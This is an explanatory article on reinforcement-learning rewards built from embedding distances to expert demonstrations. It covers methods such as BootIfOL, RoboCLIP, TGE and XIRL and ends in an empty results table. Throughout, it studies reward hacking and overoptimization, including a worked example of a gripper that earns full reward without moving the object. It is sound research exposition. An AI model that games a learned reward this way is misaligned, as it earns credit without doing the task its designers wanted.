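# How reinforcement-learning policies exploit rewards based on closeness to expert trajectories in a learned embedding

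## How closeness to an expert becomes a reward, and why it can mislead

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to act in ways that increase a numerical reward. A neural network computes an embedding reward by comparing the agent's behaviour with an expert's. The network, called an encoder, turns an observation such as a camera image into a short vector, the embedding, and the reward grows as the agent's embedding gets closer to the expert's. Researchers use embedding rewards to train robots and game-playing agents from video, mostly on tasks where success is hard to define with a formula. The encoder keeps only a small part of the information in its input. If it discards the part that distinguishes a finished task from an unfinished one, the agent can receive a high reward without finishing the task.

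### Learning from demonstrations

An agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action from what it observes. A trajectory is the sequence of observations and actions in one run of a policy from start to finish, and a rollout is a trajectory produced by the policy being trained. A trajectory's return is the sum of its rewards. Training shifts the policy toward rollouts with higher returns, and it uses no other information about what the designer wanted.

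Many games supply a reward as a score, but pouring a drink comes with no such signal. *Time-Contrastive Networks* (Sermanet, Lynch and colleagues, 2017) describes it as impractical to label every relevant aspect of pouring, such as whether a hand touches the container, how far the container tilts and how much liquid has reached the cup. Instead, a person can pour once in front of a camera, and the recording serves as the expert trajectory. Behavioural cloning, which copies the expert directly, requires a record of the expert's actions, and a video of a human hand contains no motor commands for a robot arm. A reward for resembling the video lets the robot find its own actions.

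Comparing raw pixels is a poor way to measure that resemblance. Nair, Pong and colleagues (2018) noted in *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals* that similar arrangements of objects can produce very different images. Aytar, Pfaff and colleagues (2018) tested a reward based on pixel features in *Playing hard exploration games by watching YouTube*, using three Atari games that require long exploration. Their agent scored about 17,000 points in Private Eye but made no progress in Pitfall! or Montezuma's Revenge. A useful encoder has to ignore irrelevant differences between images and keep the relevant ones.

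### What an encoder keeps

The encoder maps each observation to a point in a latent space, called its embedding. The encoder's training loss determines which observations have embeddings close together. Two kinds of loss are common.

An autoencoder pairs the encoder f with a decoder g, which tries to rebuild the observation o from its embedding. The loss is the reconstruction error ‖o − g(f(o))‖², so the embedding keeps whatever helps to rebuild the input. In images, this favours things that cover many pixels, and a robot arm usually covers more of them than the object it is meant to move. In *World Models* (2018), a paper on agents that learn a compressed model of their surroundings, the encoder for a car-racing game learned by minimizing the difference between each frame and its reconstruction, without using the racing score. That encoder was part of a variational autoencoder (VAE), which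 also pulls the embeddings toward a simple bell-shaped distribution and so affects the distances between them. Nair and colleagues trained simulated and real robot arms to push objects with VAE distances as the reward, and found that distances from an ordinary autoencoder often produced no meaningful behaviour.

A contrastive encoder has no decoder. It learns from pairs of observations, pulling "positive" pairs together in latent space and pushing "negative" pairs apart. Sermanet and colleagues filmed the same scene with two cameras. For each frame a (the anchor), the positive p was the simultaneous frame from the other camera, and the negative n was a frame from a different moment of the same recording. The loss demands

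‖f(a) − f(p)‖² + α < ‖f(a) − f(n)‖²,

where α is a fixed margin. The encoder therefore drops camera angle and background, which differ within positive pairs, and keeps something that changes with time. It need not keep everything that changes with time. The authors observed that the encoder can tell neighbouring frames apart by the amount of liquid in the cup, or by the pose of the hands and objects. For a reward that "or" is a problem, because a hand can move as if pouring over an empty cup.

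Their measurements show the imbalance. They used nearest neighbours in the latent space to test how well an encoder trained on about 11 minutes of pouring video captured several properties of a frame. The error was 7.8% for whether the hand touched the container, 10.0% for whether the container was within pouring distance, and 31.5% for whether the receiving cup held any liquid. Random matching had an error of 48.4% on the liquid property. The encoder captured this property worst of the four yes-or-no properties tested, although it is the closest to the purpose of pouring.

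Neither kind of loss includes a term for the task, so the embedding may not preserve information about the task's outcome. That depends on the training data, the size of the vector and, for a contrastive encoder, the choice of pairs.

### From distance to reward

Write φ for the encoder, oₜ for the agent's observation at step t and e for an observation of the expert. The basic embedding reward is

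rₜ = −‖φ(oₜ) − φ(e)‖,

which reaches its maximum of zero when the two vectors coincide. The designer still has to decide which expert observation to put in the place of e. A time-matched reward compares step t of the rollout with step t of the demonstration, so an agent that does everything correctly but slowly loses reward. Taking the nearest expert frame from any time forgives slowness, but it also gives the full reward to an agent that never moves, provided the expert began in the same position. A final-frame reward uses only the end of the demonstration and ignores the route. Nair and colleagues used a reward of this form, with a goal image in place of an expert's last frame. The comparison can also cover a whole clip: an encoder for video compresses the full rollout into a single vector and compares it with the vector for the expert's clip. Such a vector is a trajectory embedding, a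 term that also covers the sequence of vectors for a clip's frames.

The line of work begins with Sermanet and colleagues, whose time-matched reward combined two terms. The squared distance dominates while the embeddings are far apart, and a square-root term sharpens the signal once they are close. A robot arm trained with this reward learned from one human video to pour beads, in 10 iterations of 10 rollouts each. Aytar and colleagues trained their encoder to classify how far apart in time two video frames are, and how far apart a frame and a snippet of sound are. They then placed a checkpoint every 16 frames along one YouTube video of a game and gave the agent a reward of 0.5 whenever the cosine similarity between its embedding and one of the next two checkpoints exceeded 0.5. *Memory Based Trajectory-conditioned Policies for Learning from Sparse Rewards* (Guo, Choi and colleagues, 2019)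 adapted this reward to demonstrations taken from the agent's own earlier trajectories. *Manipulator-Independent Representations for Visual Imitation* (Zhou, Aytar and Bousmalis, 2021) applied the checkpoints to robotics, with a simulated arm that followed recordings of other grippers, a pick-up stick and a human hand. Its encoder's weights were frozen while the policy trained.

### A gripper that leaves its object behind

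A small example shows how such a reward can go wrong. A gripper has to push an object from position 0 to position 1. The gripper's position is x and the object's is y. In every demonstration the two move together, so the recorded states (x, y) all lie on the line from (0,0) to (1,1). A linear autoencoder compresses each state into one number z and rebuilds both positions from it.

Since x and y are always equal in the data, one number is enough to rebuild them without error. Training with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, gives

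z = (x + y)/√2,

up to its sign and a slight shrinkage that the arithmetic below leaves out. Kunin, Bloom and colleagues (2019), in *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders*, proved the general result: with this penalty the encoder and decoder become transposes of each other and recover the directions in which the data vary most. Here that direction is the diagonal. Any weight perpendicular to it would add to the penalty without improving the reconstruction.

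The expert finishes at (1,1), where z = √2. With a final-frame reward, four states compare as follows.

| State (gripper, object) | Task done | z | Reward | Reconstruction | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0), the start | no | 0 | −1.41 | (0,0) | 0 |
| (1,0) | no | 0.71 | −0.71 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.71 |
| (2,0) | no | 1.41 | 0 | (1,1) | 1.41 |
| (1,1), the expert's end | yes | 1.41 | 0 | (1,1) | 0 |

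At (2,0) the gripper has travelled twice the required distance and the object has not moved, yet z is exactly the expert's. This is a false positive, a state that the learned reward scores highly although the task is not done. Every small movement of the gripper alone increases the reward, and by (1,0) the agent has already halved its starting distance to the expert's z, so a learning algorithm would not need luck to reach (2,0).

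The decoder's reconstruction error can expose the problem. The decoder rebuilds (2,0) as (1,1), an error of √2, while every demonstrated state has an error of zero. In general the error is |x − y|/√2, which is proportional to the gap between gripper and object that the encoder discarded. The error would be smaller in a camera image, where a small object in the wrong place changes few pixels. A contrastive encoder trained on the same demonstrations can also learn x + y, because that sum separates early moments from late ones, but it has no decoder and so gives no reconstruction error to check. Checking whether the agent's embedding lies near familiar embeddings would not help either, since (2,0) has exactly the same embedding as a demonstrated state.

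Without weight decay, the outcome is less predictable. If the decoder copies z into both coordinates, an encoder that keeps only the gripper position (z = x) reconstructs the diagonal perfectly, and so does one that keeps only the object position (z = y). The gripper-only encoder wrongly gives the full reward at (1,0), while the object-only encoder gives a correct reward everywhere. Their training losses are identical, so checking them on the demonstrations can't show which is safe to use.

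One defence is to train an ensemble of reward models and use their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. In this example, the gripper-only encoder gives a reward of 0 at (1,0) and the object-only encoder gives −1, so an uncertainty penalty would lower the reward there. This works only if the models differ. If they all train on the same demonstrations with the same weight decay, they all learn x + y, up to sign, and agree perfectly at (2,0).

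Online refinement continues training the encoder on the policy's own rollouts. It is meant to reduce distribution shift, the difference between the data the encoder learned from and the data the policy later produces. Nair and colleagues warned that an improving policy may reach states for which the encoder's output is arbitrary. They fine-tuned their VAE on newly collected images, and performance improved. But training on more data doesn't always help. Suppose the linear autoencoder, without bias terms, is retrained on an equal mix of demonstrated states and gripper-only states spread evenly from (0,0) to (2,0). Its direction turns toward the gripper's axis, and the false positive moves from (2,0) to about (1.24, 0), nearer the start. Adding a second number to the embedding would solve the problem here, because the autoencoder could then keep x and y separate.

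The choice of contrastive pairs can help too. Zhou and colleagues paired simulated recordings of a robot arm with copies in which the arm was invisible and only the objects moved. Encoding the arm's position does not help the encoder place both versions at the same point. They also added pairs in which the arm's appearance varied, so that the encoder would still represent roughly where the arm was.

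### Where the reward can fail

In the gripper example the encoder is at fault, since it maps two different outcomes to one vector. Zhou and colleagues compared several encoders for their checkpoint-following agent, using demonstrations by a three-fingered Jaco hand. With a time-contrastive encoder, the agent lifted the object in 85% of attempts but never stacked it on another. With their own encoder, it succeeded in 100% of lifting attempts and 81% of stacking attempts. Similarly, Sermanet and colleagues found that the real pouring robot learned the task with the two-camera encoder but failed with encoders trained on the same videos without the pairing of views. Both comparisons show that the encoder matters, but they are weaker evidence of false positives, because a policy can also fail when the reward gives it too little guidance, and a low success rate does not show which problem occurred.

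Even with a good encoder, the reference embedding can be poor. When Zhou and colleagues used recordings with an invisible arm as demonstrations, nothing in the picture moved until the arm touched an object. The first checkpoints were therefore probably identical to the opening frame, and an agent could satisfy them by standing still. Stacking success was 38%, less than half the rate with the Jaco hand, even though the encoder had been trained on invisible-arm recordings and had never seen the Jaco hand. A reference can also blend several endings, since a method called XIRL averages the final embeddings of many demonstrations into one goal.

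The rule for comparing the two embeddings is another source of error. When Nair and colleagues kept the encoder fixed and changed only the distance measure, plain Euclidean distance did much better than a version that weighted each dimension by the encoder's estimate of its precision. They suspected that very small variances had made some rewards enormous. The reward threshold also depends on the encoder. Aytar and colleagues set theirs at 0.5 for learned embeddings but needed 0.92 for pixel features, so a value that works with one encoder may be far too lenient with another. Distance may also have little to do with progress. In *Self-supervised Learning of Image Embedding for Continuous Control*, Florensa, Degrave and colleagues (2019) objected that VAE distances do not reflect how many actions separate two states. One of their test environments is a U-shaped maze, where a ball pressed against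 the dividing wall can look close to a goal on the other side but still have most of the route left to travel. Optimal-transport rewards, which pair up the frames of two clips to minimize the total distance between them, can also match the right frames in the wrong order.

### Reward hacking and overoptimization

In reward hacking, a policy gains learned reward through false positives instead of by doing the task, for example by driving the gripper to (2,0). *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey mainly about language models, cites a stricter definition, under which optimizing the imperfect reward must make expected performance on the true objective worse. The stricter definition would not count the example, because the object is no worse off at (2,0) than it was at the start.

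Reward overoptimization occurs when further optimization raises the learned reward while true performance stalls or falls. Suppose an early policy pushes the object halfway, to (0.5, 0.5), for a reward of −0.71. A later policy does the same, then slides the gripper on without the object to (1.5, 0.5). The reward rises to zero, but the object stays where it was. Anyone watching only the reward would see steady improvement. Wang and colleagues treat overoptimization as closely related to reward hacking and trace both to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In their account, a compressed reward gives different behaviours the same score, and optimization pushes the policy toward whichever high-scoring behaviour is easiest. In the gripper example, all states on the line x + y = 2 get the same score.

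A policy may not find a false positive even if one exists. For example, no policy could reach the hypothetical state (2,0) if the gripper's track ended at 1. Policies trained with imperfect encoders have also performed well. Aytar and colleagues checked their encoder by matching each frame of one video to its nearest neighbour in another, then matching that neighbour back to the first video. Only 44.2% of frames returned to within one frame of where they started. Yet the agent trained on the embedding reward alone averaged 37,232.7 points in Montezuma's Revenge, compared with 4,743 for an average human player. It also beat the human average in Pitfall! and Private Eye.

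Those game scores measure task success, meaning whether the agent did the intended task, judged without the learned reward. Such a measure is often missing during training. When Nair and colleagues trained a real robot arm to push a puck, they had no record of the puck's true position, so their learning curve showed only the latent distance that the policy was optimizing. To confirm that the puck was arriving near its goal, they measured the remaining gap by hand after 15 test rollouts. The gap averaged 4.5 centimetres.

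## BootIfOL and RoboCLIP: comparing whole clips with an expert's

A single frame cannot show whether a robot hand is moving toward a drawer or away from it, so some researchers compare the trajectory embeddings of whole clips. A clip encoder can register the order of events, but it has to compress far more. BootIfOL, introduced in *Imitation from Observation With Bootstrapped Contrastive Learning* (Sonwa, Hansen and Belilovsky, 2023), reduces a clip of 50 to 60 frames to 128 numbers and rewards the agent for bringing those numbers close to an expert's.

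### BootIfOL's encoder and reward

The encoder has two parts. The first embeds each frame, processing lightness and colour separately. It is trained with three losses: an autoencoder's reconstruction error, a triplet loss that pulls together frames that are close in time and pushes apart frames that are not, and a contrastive loss that pulls together the lightness and colour embeddings of the same frame.

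The second part is an LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads the frame embeddings in order and updates a running summary. Its output at step t is the embedding of the clip so far. One loss trains it to predict the frame embeddings that come next. Another separates expert clips from non-expert clips:

L = −log [ h(z, z⁺) / (h(z, z⁺) + Σᵢ h(z, zᵢ⁻)) ], with h(a, b) = exp(cos(a, b)/τ).

Here z and z⁺ are embeddings of two clips from the same group, the zᵢ⁻ are embeddings of clips from the other group, and τ is a constant. The loss is small when embeddings of clips from the same group point in similar directions and those of clips from different groups do not. This is the only one of the five losses that distinguishes expert behaviour from other behaviour.

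Write F for the two parts together. At the start of each episode, the algorithm draws one expert clip at random, and at step t the agent receives

rₜ = −‖F(o₀, …, oₜ) − F(e₀, …, eₜ)‖.

At each step, the reward compares the agent's clip so far with the expert's clip up to the same point in time. Starting positions are random, so the two clips may begin from different arrangements. A useful embedding therefore has to capture what successful clips have in common.

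The separating loss depends only on the angle between two embeddings, while the reward also depends on their lengths. Suppose the expert's embedding has length 1 and the agent's lies at 120° to it. If the agent's embedding also has length 1, the distance between them is 1.73. As the agent's embedding shrinks toward length zero, the distance falls toward 1, so the reward rises although the angle has not changed. Sonwa and colleagues did not test whether a policy exploited this difference.

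### The agent's own rollouts as negatives

BootIfOL trains in two phases, the Alignment Phase and the Interactive Phase. In the Alignment Phase, the encoder trains only on expert clips and clips from a random policy. The standard version uses 5,000 expert clips per task, recorded from an agent that had already learned the task. In the Interactive Phase, a new policy trains on the embedding reward for 1.55 million steps. Sonwa and colleagues argue that distribution shift makes the distances from the Alignment Phase encoder inconsistent as the policy improves. They therefore update the encoder every 50 steps, using the agent's rollouts as the non-expert clips, and freeze it after 375,000 steps.

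In the gripper example, the expert's clips show the gripper moving steadily to the right with the object, while random clips show it jittering near the start. An encoder can separate the two groups by the gripper's motion alone, so a policy that slides the gripper to the right without the object would score well. Once such rollouts are included as negatives, the gripper's motion no longer separates the groups, and the encoder has to take the object into account.

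The same procedure can do harm later, because the algorithm uses every rollout as a negative (non-expert) example, even after the policy has learned to push the object. The encoder can then lower its loss only by picking up differences unrelated to the task, and the reward starts to penalize successful rollouts. Freezing the encoder prevents this, but it also ends the correction of false positives, because the last 1.175 million steps, about three quarters of the policy's training, supply no negatives.

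### BootIfOL's results and ablations

Sonwa and colleagues tested the method on seven simulated tasks and measured success with each environment's own reward. The table gives their results on four tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 1. Context Translation is an earlier method that predicts a reference trajectory from expert clips. VIRL, described below, is an earlier method that compares clips.

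| Task | BootIfOL | VIRL | Context Translation, 10 expert clips | Context Translation, 1 expert clip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher Hard | 0.99 | 0.0 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Finger Turn Easy | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Hopper Stand | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Walker Run | 0.06 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.03 |

BootIfOL almost matched the expert at moving an arm to a target but barely improved on a random policy at running. A fourth method, GAIfO, did poorly on all four tasks. It trains a discriminator, a network that distinguishes the agent's images from the expert's, and rewards the agent for images that the discriminator misclassifies as the expert's.

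The other three tasks come from Meta-world, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. With a frame encoder trained from scratch, BootIfOL scored 0.0 on Button Press, 0.25 on Plate Slide and 0.53 on Drawer Close. Sonwa and colleagues then used larger images and built the encoder on EfficientNet, a network pretrained on many photographs. The score rose to 0.70 on Button Press and 0.91 on Drawer Close but stayed at 0.25 on Plate Slide. The improvement on Button Press suggests that the first encoder had failed to capture something in the frames that the reward depended on. Sonwa and colleagues suspect the LSTM kept Plate Slide from improving.

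The BootIfOL ablations used Reacher Hard. Skipping the Alignment Phase made the agent far worse, and updating the encoder throughout the policy's training recovered only some of the loss. Other runs kept the Alignment Phase and varied how long the encoder trained afterwards. With no further updates, the agent did not learn. Longer updating helped at first, and 375,000 steps brought the agent close to the expert's return. When the updates continued for all 1.55 million steps, the policy eventually collapsed.

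The failure without updates could mean that the policy exploited an encoder trained only on expert and random behaviour. But the policy would also fail if the reward gave it no useful direction, and Sonwa and colleagues lean toward this explanation, calling the rewards non-informative. Plotting the learned reward beside the task return would distinguish the two, because only exploitation makes the learned reward climb while the return stays flat. The paper reports only the returns, so exploitation in BootIfOL is inferred from an ablation and was not observed directly.

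The BootIfOL paper attributes the late collapse to the changing encoder, which made the reward brittle. The algorithm stores each reward and reuses it later, so the policy learns from the outputs of many encoder versions at once. The labelling problem may have contributed too. The LSTM's loss rose slightly during the second phase, which the paper attributes to the encoder becoming less able to distinguish the agent's clips from the expert's.

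Another ablation is relevant to what the frame encoder discards. The policy normally learns its own way to process images, but it did worse on Reacher Hard when Sonwa and colleagues gave it BootIfOL's frame embeddings instead. They concluded that the embeddings carried biases that limited the policy's understanding of the scene. The ablation tested the embeddings as input to the policy, but the reward relies on them too.

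### Berseth and colleagues: an encoder trained alongside the policy

Using rollouts as negatives goes back to VIRL, introduced in *Towards Learning to Imitate from a Single Video Demonstration* (Berseth, Golemo and Pal, 2023; first version 2019). VIRL uses a Siamese recurrent network, in which one network with a memory encodes both the agent's clip and the expert's. Its negative pairs include an agent clip paired with an expert clip, as well as clips with their frames shuffled or reversed. Training alternates between the encoder and the policy from the start.

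VIRL's reward adds two distances, one between the clips so far and one between the current frames. In an ablation on a simulated humanoid, the combination worked best. With the clip distance alone, the policy learned quickly at first but had difficulty reaching a precise match. It learned slowly with the frame distance alone, because an agent that fell out of step with the demonstration received little reward.

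Berseth and colleagues also reached a different conclusion about pretraining. They found that learning the distance too quickly could destabilize training, because the changing rewards could push the agent into behaviour it did not recover from. BootIfOL depended on its Alignment Phase. The amount of data may explain the difference. VIRL imitates a single demonstration, and its pretrained encoder overfitted, whereas BootIfOL's encoder had thousands of expert clips. Berseth and colleagues greatly improved performance on a running task by adding recordings of other motions, such as backflips and dancing, to the encoder's training data.

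Berseth and colleagues also trained GAIfO on the same tasks, and some of its agents behaved in a way that looks like a false positive. Some moved jerkily, while others stood still in the average pose of the demonstration. The researchers explain that both behaviours lie within the distribution of demonstrated images but do not reproduce the sequence of movements. An agent standing in that pose could score well with a discriminator that ignores the order of images. This evidence is more direct than BootIfOL's because trained policies showed the behaviour. But it concerns a discriminator rather than an embedding distance, and the researchers did not report the motionless agents' rewards.

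### RoboCLIP: one score from a frozen encoder

Sontakke, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *RoboCLIP*, avoided training an encoder altogether. They used S3D, a network pretrained on short videos of people doing everyday activities, together with text describing them. S3D embeds the agent's whole episode as one vector zᵛ and a description of the task as another, zᵈ. The description can be a video or a sentence such as "robot closing green drawer". The agent receives nothing until the episode ends, and then receives

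r = zᵈ · zᵛ.

S3D's weights never change, so the reward cannot drift as BootIfOL's did, but it also cannot adapt when the policy produces clips unlike anything in the pretraining videos, which contained no robot manipulation. The score is a scalar product of unnormalized vectors, so it grows with the length of zᵛ as well as with its alignment to zᵈ. If the cosine between them is 0.5, doubling the length of zᵛ raises the reward as much as aligning it perfectly with zᵈ would.

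Before training any policy, Sontakke and colleagues collected ten videos for each of several Meta-world tasks, with varying amounts of true reward. For each task, the RoboCLIP score correlated best with the true reward when it used the correct description. This check did not cover videos produced by a policy being trained to raise the score.

RoboCLIP then trained policies on three Meta-world tasks described in words: closing a drawer, closing a door and pressing a button. These policies earned more than twice the true reward of GAIL and AIRL, two imitation methods that received the exact simulator state of a single demonstration. In a simulated kitchen, RoboCLIP used one robot video for each of three tasks: moving a kettle, opening a sliding cabinet and opening a hinged cabinet. It learned all three, while the competing agents generally did not touch the objects. RoboCLIP also used videos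 of a human or an animated hand as references for three Meta-world tasks.

To open the hinged kitchen cabinet, the demonstrator twirled the robot's wrist, and the trained policy twirled its wrist too. The policy missed the handle but opened the cabinet by pushing near the hinge. Sontakke and colleagues suggest that the S3D embedding captured the motion even where it could not represent the unfamiliar kitchen meaningfully. Copying the motion was enough here because it happened to open the door. An agent that copied the twirl without touching the cabinet might also receive a high score, but they did not test such a clip.

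On harder tasks, with text or human video as the reference, the robot sometimes approached the object without completing the task. Much of a successful clip shows this approach, so these policies may have earned high rewards without succeeding. They may just as easily have stopped improving because a single score at the end of each episode gave them too little guidance. The paper does not compare these policies' learned rewards with those of successful clips. Fine-tuning on one demonstration that included the expert's actions raised the true reward by about 200% on tasks such as opening a faucet and pushing a coffee cup.

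Sontakke and colleagues also found that one demonstration worked better than two or four. They suspect that the scalar product combines the embeddings of several demonstrations into one that may not match any successful clip. The algebra supports this, since z₁ · zᵛ + z₂ · zᵛ = (z₁ + z₂) · zᵛ, so the agent is rewarded for matching the sum of the demonstrations' embeddings. Results were very poor when they replaced S3D with CLIP, a network that embeds single images, and scored only the last frame against a sentence. They attribute this to CLIP's lack of information about motion and task completion.

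Sontakke and colleagues trained for a fixed number of steps and then kept the version of the policy with the best true reward, which would have hidden reward overoptimization. If a policy had improved and then begun to fail at the task while its RoboCLIP score kept rising, they would have kept the earlier version. They acknowledge this limitation, noting that a robot outside simulation has no true reward to select by and that a person would have to monitor its progress.

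### TGE: scoring a fixed set of recordings

A policy trained with BootIfOL or RoboCLIP keeps producing new clips for the encoder to score, so training becomes a search for high-scoring clips. TGE, the method in *Imitation from Observations with Trajectory-Level Generative Embeddings* (Qu, Li and Zhang, 2026), collects no new trajectories during training. It uses offline reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns only from a fixed dataset. It also works with simulator states instead of images.

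The encoder is half of a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove artificial noise from its training data. Qu and colleagues trained it on 32-step segments of the dataset. They then embedded every segment, scaled each embedding to length 1 and compared it with segments from one expert episode. With its standard settings, the reward for a segment is

r = −(1/10) Σₖ log(1 + dₖ),

where d₁ to d₁₀ are the distances to the ten nearest expert segments. Since all embeddings have length 1, no distance exceeds 2 and every reward lies between −1.10 and 0. A segment cannot gain reward through the length of its embedding, as it might in RoboCLIP.

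All scoring finishes before the policy starts to train, so the new policy's rollouts never go through the encoder. A false positive can therefore earn reward only if the recordings already contain it. In the gripper example, a dataset in which the gripper never passes position 1 could not contain the false positive at (2,0).

Offline training still leaves some risk. Recordings of failed attempts may include segments that resemble the expert's, and the policy can combine parts of different recordings to reach those segments more often than any recorded agent did. It may also overestimate the value of actions missing from the dataset. ReBRAC, one of the two learning algorithms in the study, counters this by penalizing actions that differ from the recorded ones. Qu and colleagues strengthened that penalty where the TGE reward was high. If a recorded action wrongly received a high reward, the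 policy would therefore also be penalized more for departing from it.

The results give no direct sign of exploitation, but some are hard to interpret. On a door-opening task with a simulated hand, TGE scored 98.02 with the learning algorithm IQL and 101.43 with ReBRAC when the dataset combined human attempts with expert episodes. When attempts by a cloned policy replaced the human ones, the scores fell to 0.02 and 11.20. DILO, a competing method that estimates how often the expert visits each state relative to the dataset, scored 100.90 on the cloned data.

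Qu and colleagues suggest that cloned data suits DILO because one fairly consistent policy produced it. Another possible explanation is the share of expert data in each mixture. Each dataset included 30 expert episodes of 200 steps, which made up about 47% of the human mixture but only 0.6% of the cloned one. The encoder may also have represented the failed cloned attempts much like expert ones. Comparing the rewards of those attempts with the rewards of expert segments would test this, but the paper shows such a comparison only for two locomotion datasets.

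The learning algorithm can matter as much as the reward. On a running task with few expert episodes among mostly random ones, TGE scored 5.76 with IQL and 89.70 with ReBRAC, using the same embedding distances. A low score is therefore weak evidence that an embedding reward is wrong. Performance also fell substantially when Qu and colleagues shortened the segments from 32 steps to one.

### LatentMimic and NIL: what similarity leaves out

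An encoder that discards information can also be useful. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LatentMimic*, wanted a four-legged robot to copy a dog's gait, recorded on flat ground, and still be able to lift its feet higher on stairs. A reward for matching every joint would penalize the higher step. They expressed the problem with the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For full motions X and their embeddings Z,

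D(P_ref(X) ‖ P_π(X)) = D(P_ref(Z) ‖ P_π(Z)) + E[ D(P_ref(X|Z) ‖ P_π(X|Z)) ],

where P_ref describes the recorded dog, P_π the robot's policy, and E an average over the dog's embeddings. The first term on the right is the mismatch that the embeddings reveal. The second is the mismatch between motions that share an embedding. LatentMimic drops the second term, so the robot can change its steps without penalty as long as the embedding stays the same. False positives of the kind in the gripper example fall under the same term, because the states (1,1) and (2,0) have identical embeddings.

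The robot's reward is exp(−0.01 D), where D measures how far the embedding of its recent motion is from that of a predicted target. Wang, Liu and colleagues report that this reward alone was enough to learn a gait on flat ground. But they also ended an episode whenever any joint strayed too far from its target. The limit began at about 0.5 radians and loosened to 2π, a full turn, so early training included a direct check on the pose. The encoder kept training on an equal mix of recorded and simulated motion until the two converged. Unlike BootIfOL's encoder, it learned to reconstruct the simulated clips and did not push them away from the recorded ones.

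In all four gaits, the robot stayed closer to the reference path with LatentMimic than with two competing methods. For rough terrain, Wang, Liu and colleagues added a reward for speed and orientation and another for staying close to the flat-ground policy. They also retrained the network that predicts target motions on the 10% of transitions with the highest reward. This retraining adapted the targets to the terrain, and without it the highest stair level the robot reached fell from 45 to 18. Retraining could also turn a high-scoring mistake into a future target, though they reported no such case. They did not test the latent reward without the joint limit.

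In *NIL* (2026), Albaba, Li and colleagues trained simulated robots to imitate a reference clip made by a video generator. A frozen video encoder embeds the last eight frames of the reference and of the simulation, and the reward includes the cosine similarity between the two vectors. They considered this similarity insufficient alone because it lacks precise spatial guidance. They added the overlap between the robot's outlines in the two videos (the shared area divided by the combined area) and penalties for unsteady movement.

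A humanoid robot walked well when trained with all three components, but with video similarity alone it walked jerkily and stopped partway. Outline overlap alone did not produce continuous walking either, and removing only the overlap left the gait slightly distorted. The robot may have stopped because the encoder's input did not show how far it had travelled, since Albaba and colleagues masked out the background and used a camera that follows the robot. Another possible reason is that eight frames at 100 frames per second cover less than a tenth of a second, in which a slow step and a pause can look much alike. The policy trained on embedding similarity alone failed, but the ablation does not give its similarity score, so it does not establish that standing still was well rewarded.

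## XIRL: a goal embedding averaged from imperfect demonstrations

A reward for matching an expert's clip is hard to use when the agent's body forces it to move differently. A human hand can scoop up five pens at once and drop them into a cup, while a two-fingered gripper may have to carry them one at a time. For such cases, *XIRL* (Zakka, Zeng and colleagues, 2021) replaces the reference clip with a single goal embedding, the average of the embeddings of the demonstrations' final frames. The method assumes that every demonstration succeeds, and failed ones can damage both the encoder and the goal embedding.

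### Temporal cycle-consistency

XIRL trains its encoder with temporal cycle-consistency (TCC), which learns to match frames across different videos of the same task without labeled matches. Given two videos with frame embeddings a₀, a₁, … and b₀, b₁, …, one training step works as follows.

1. Pick a frame t from the first video.
2. Find its "soft" nearest neighbour in the second video, a weighted average b̃ = Σ wₖbₖ. The weights wₖ are proportional to exp(−‖aₜ − bₖ‖²), so close frames count most.
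3. Return to the first video in the same way. Give each frame k a weight vₖ proportional to exp(−‖b̃ − aₖ‖²), and compute the average frame number μ = Σ k·vₖ.
4. Adjust the encoder to reduce the loss (μ − t)².

The loss is small when the round trip ends at the frame where it began. Minimizing it tends to give frames from the same stage of the task similar embeddings, even if one agent works much more slowly than the other.

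After training, Zakka and colleagues freeze the encoder φ and average the embeddings of the N final frames:

g = (1/N) Σᵢ φ(final frame of demonstration i).

The reward in state s is

r(s) = −(1/κ)·‖φ(s) − g‖²,

where κ is the average distance between the demonstrations' opening frames and g. It keeps the rewards in a convenient range.

Zakka and colleagues tested XIRL on X-MAGICAL, a simulated two-dimensional task in which an agent pushes three blocks into a marked zone. The agent's body is a short, medium or long stick, or a two-armed gripper. They trained the encoder on successful demonstrations from three of these bodies, then trained a policy for the fourth. XIRL's policies learned faster than policies trained on other learned rewards, including one that used the same averaged-goal rule with a time-contrastive encoder. They also learned at least as fast as policies trained on the true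 reward, which stays at zero until a block reaches the zone.

XIRL also scored some recorded failures. In one real video, a person was supposed to move pens into one cup and then into another, but left them in the first. The reward ended at roughly half that of a successful run. That result is reassuring, but nobody had trained a policy to search for failures that score higher.

### What a failed demonstration does to the encoder

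The gripper example shows how a failed demonstration can mislead TCC. Each video has three frames, from the start, middle and end. One encoder tracks the object's position (φ = 4y) and another the gripper's (φ = 4x). The factor of 4 only spreads the embeddings enough to make the matching sharp.

In successful videos, both encoders produce the embeddings 0, 2 and 4 and have an average loss of about 0.0003, so TCC does not favour either. Suppose a successful video is then paired with a failed one, in which the gripper travels to 1 and leaves the object at 0. The gripper encoder still produces 0, 2 and 4 for both videos, so its loss stays the same. The object encoder produces 0, 0 and 0 for the failed video, and its loss, averaged over both directions, rises to about 1.15. Training therefore favours the encoder that ignores the object, which gives a false positive at (1,0).

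Mattson, Aribandi and Brown (2024), in *Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations*, tested XIRL on imperfect demonstrations. They added random actions to policies that could solve the X-MAGICAL task, which made the policies worse, and balanced the recordings so that each number of blocks reaching the zone was equally represented. The training set had 200 recordings each from the short stick, the long stick and the gripper. They then trained policies for the medium stick, which the reward models had never seen.

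They compared XIRL with three methods that use human feedback, which they simulated from the true reward. X-RLHF has no goal embedding and instead trains a network on comparisons of two recordings to predict the reward directly. XTriplets trains an encoder on rankings of three recordings and then applies XIRL's reward. XIRL-Buckets sorts the recordings into 18 groups of similar quality and applies TCC only within each group, so it never aligns a complete failure with a success. The table also includes a classifier trained to recognize goal states. "Pairs in the right order" is the share of pairs that the learned reward ranked in the same order as the true reward, measured on 400 test recordings of the medium stick.

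| Reward | Feedback or labels | Pairs in the right order | Resulting policy |
|---|---|---|---|
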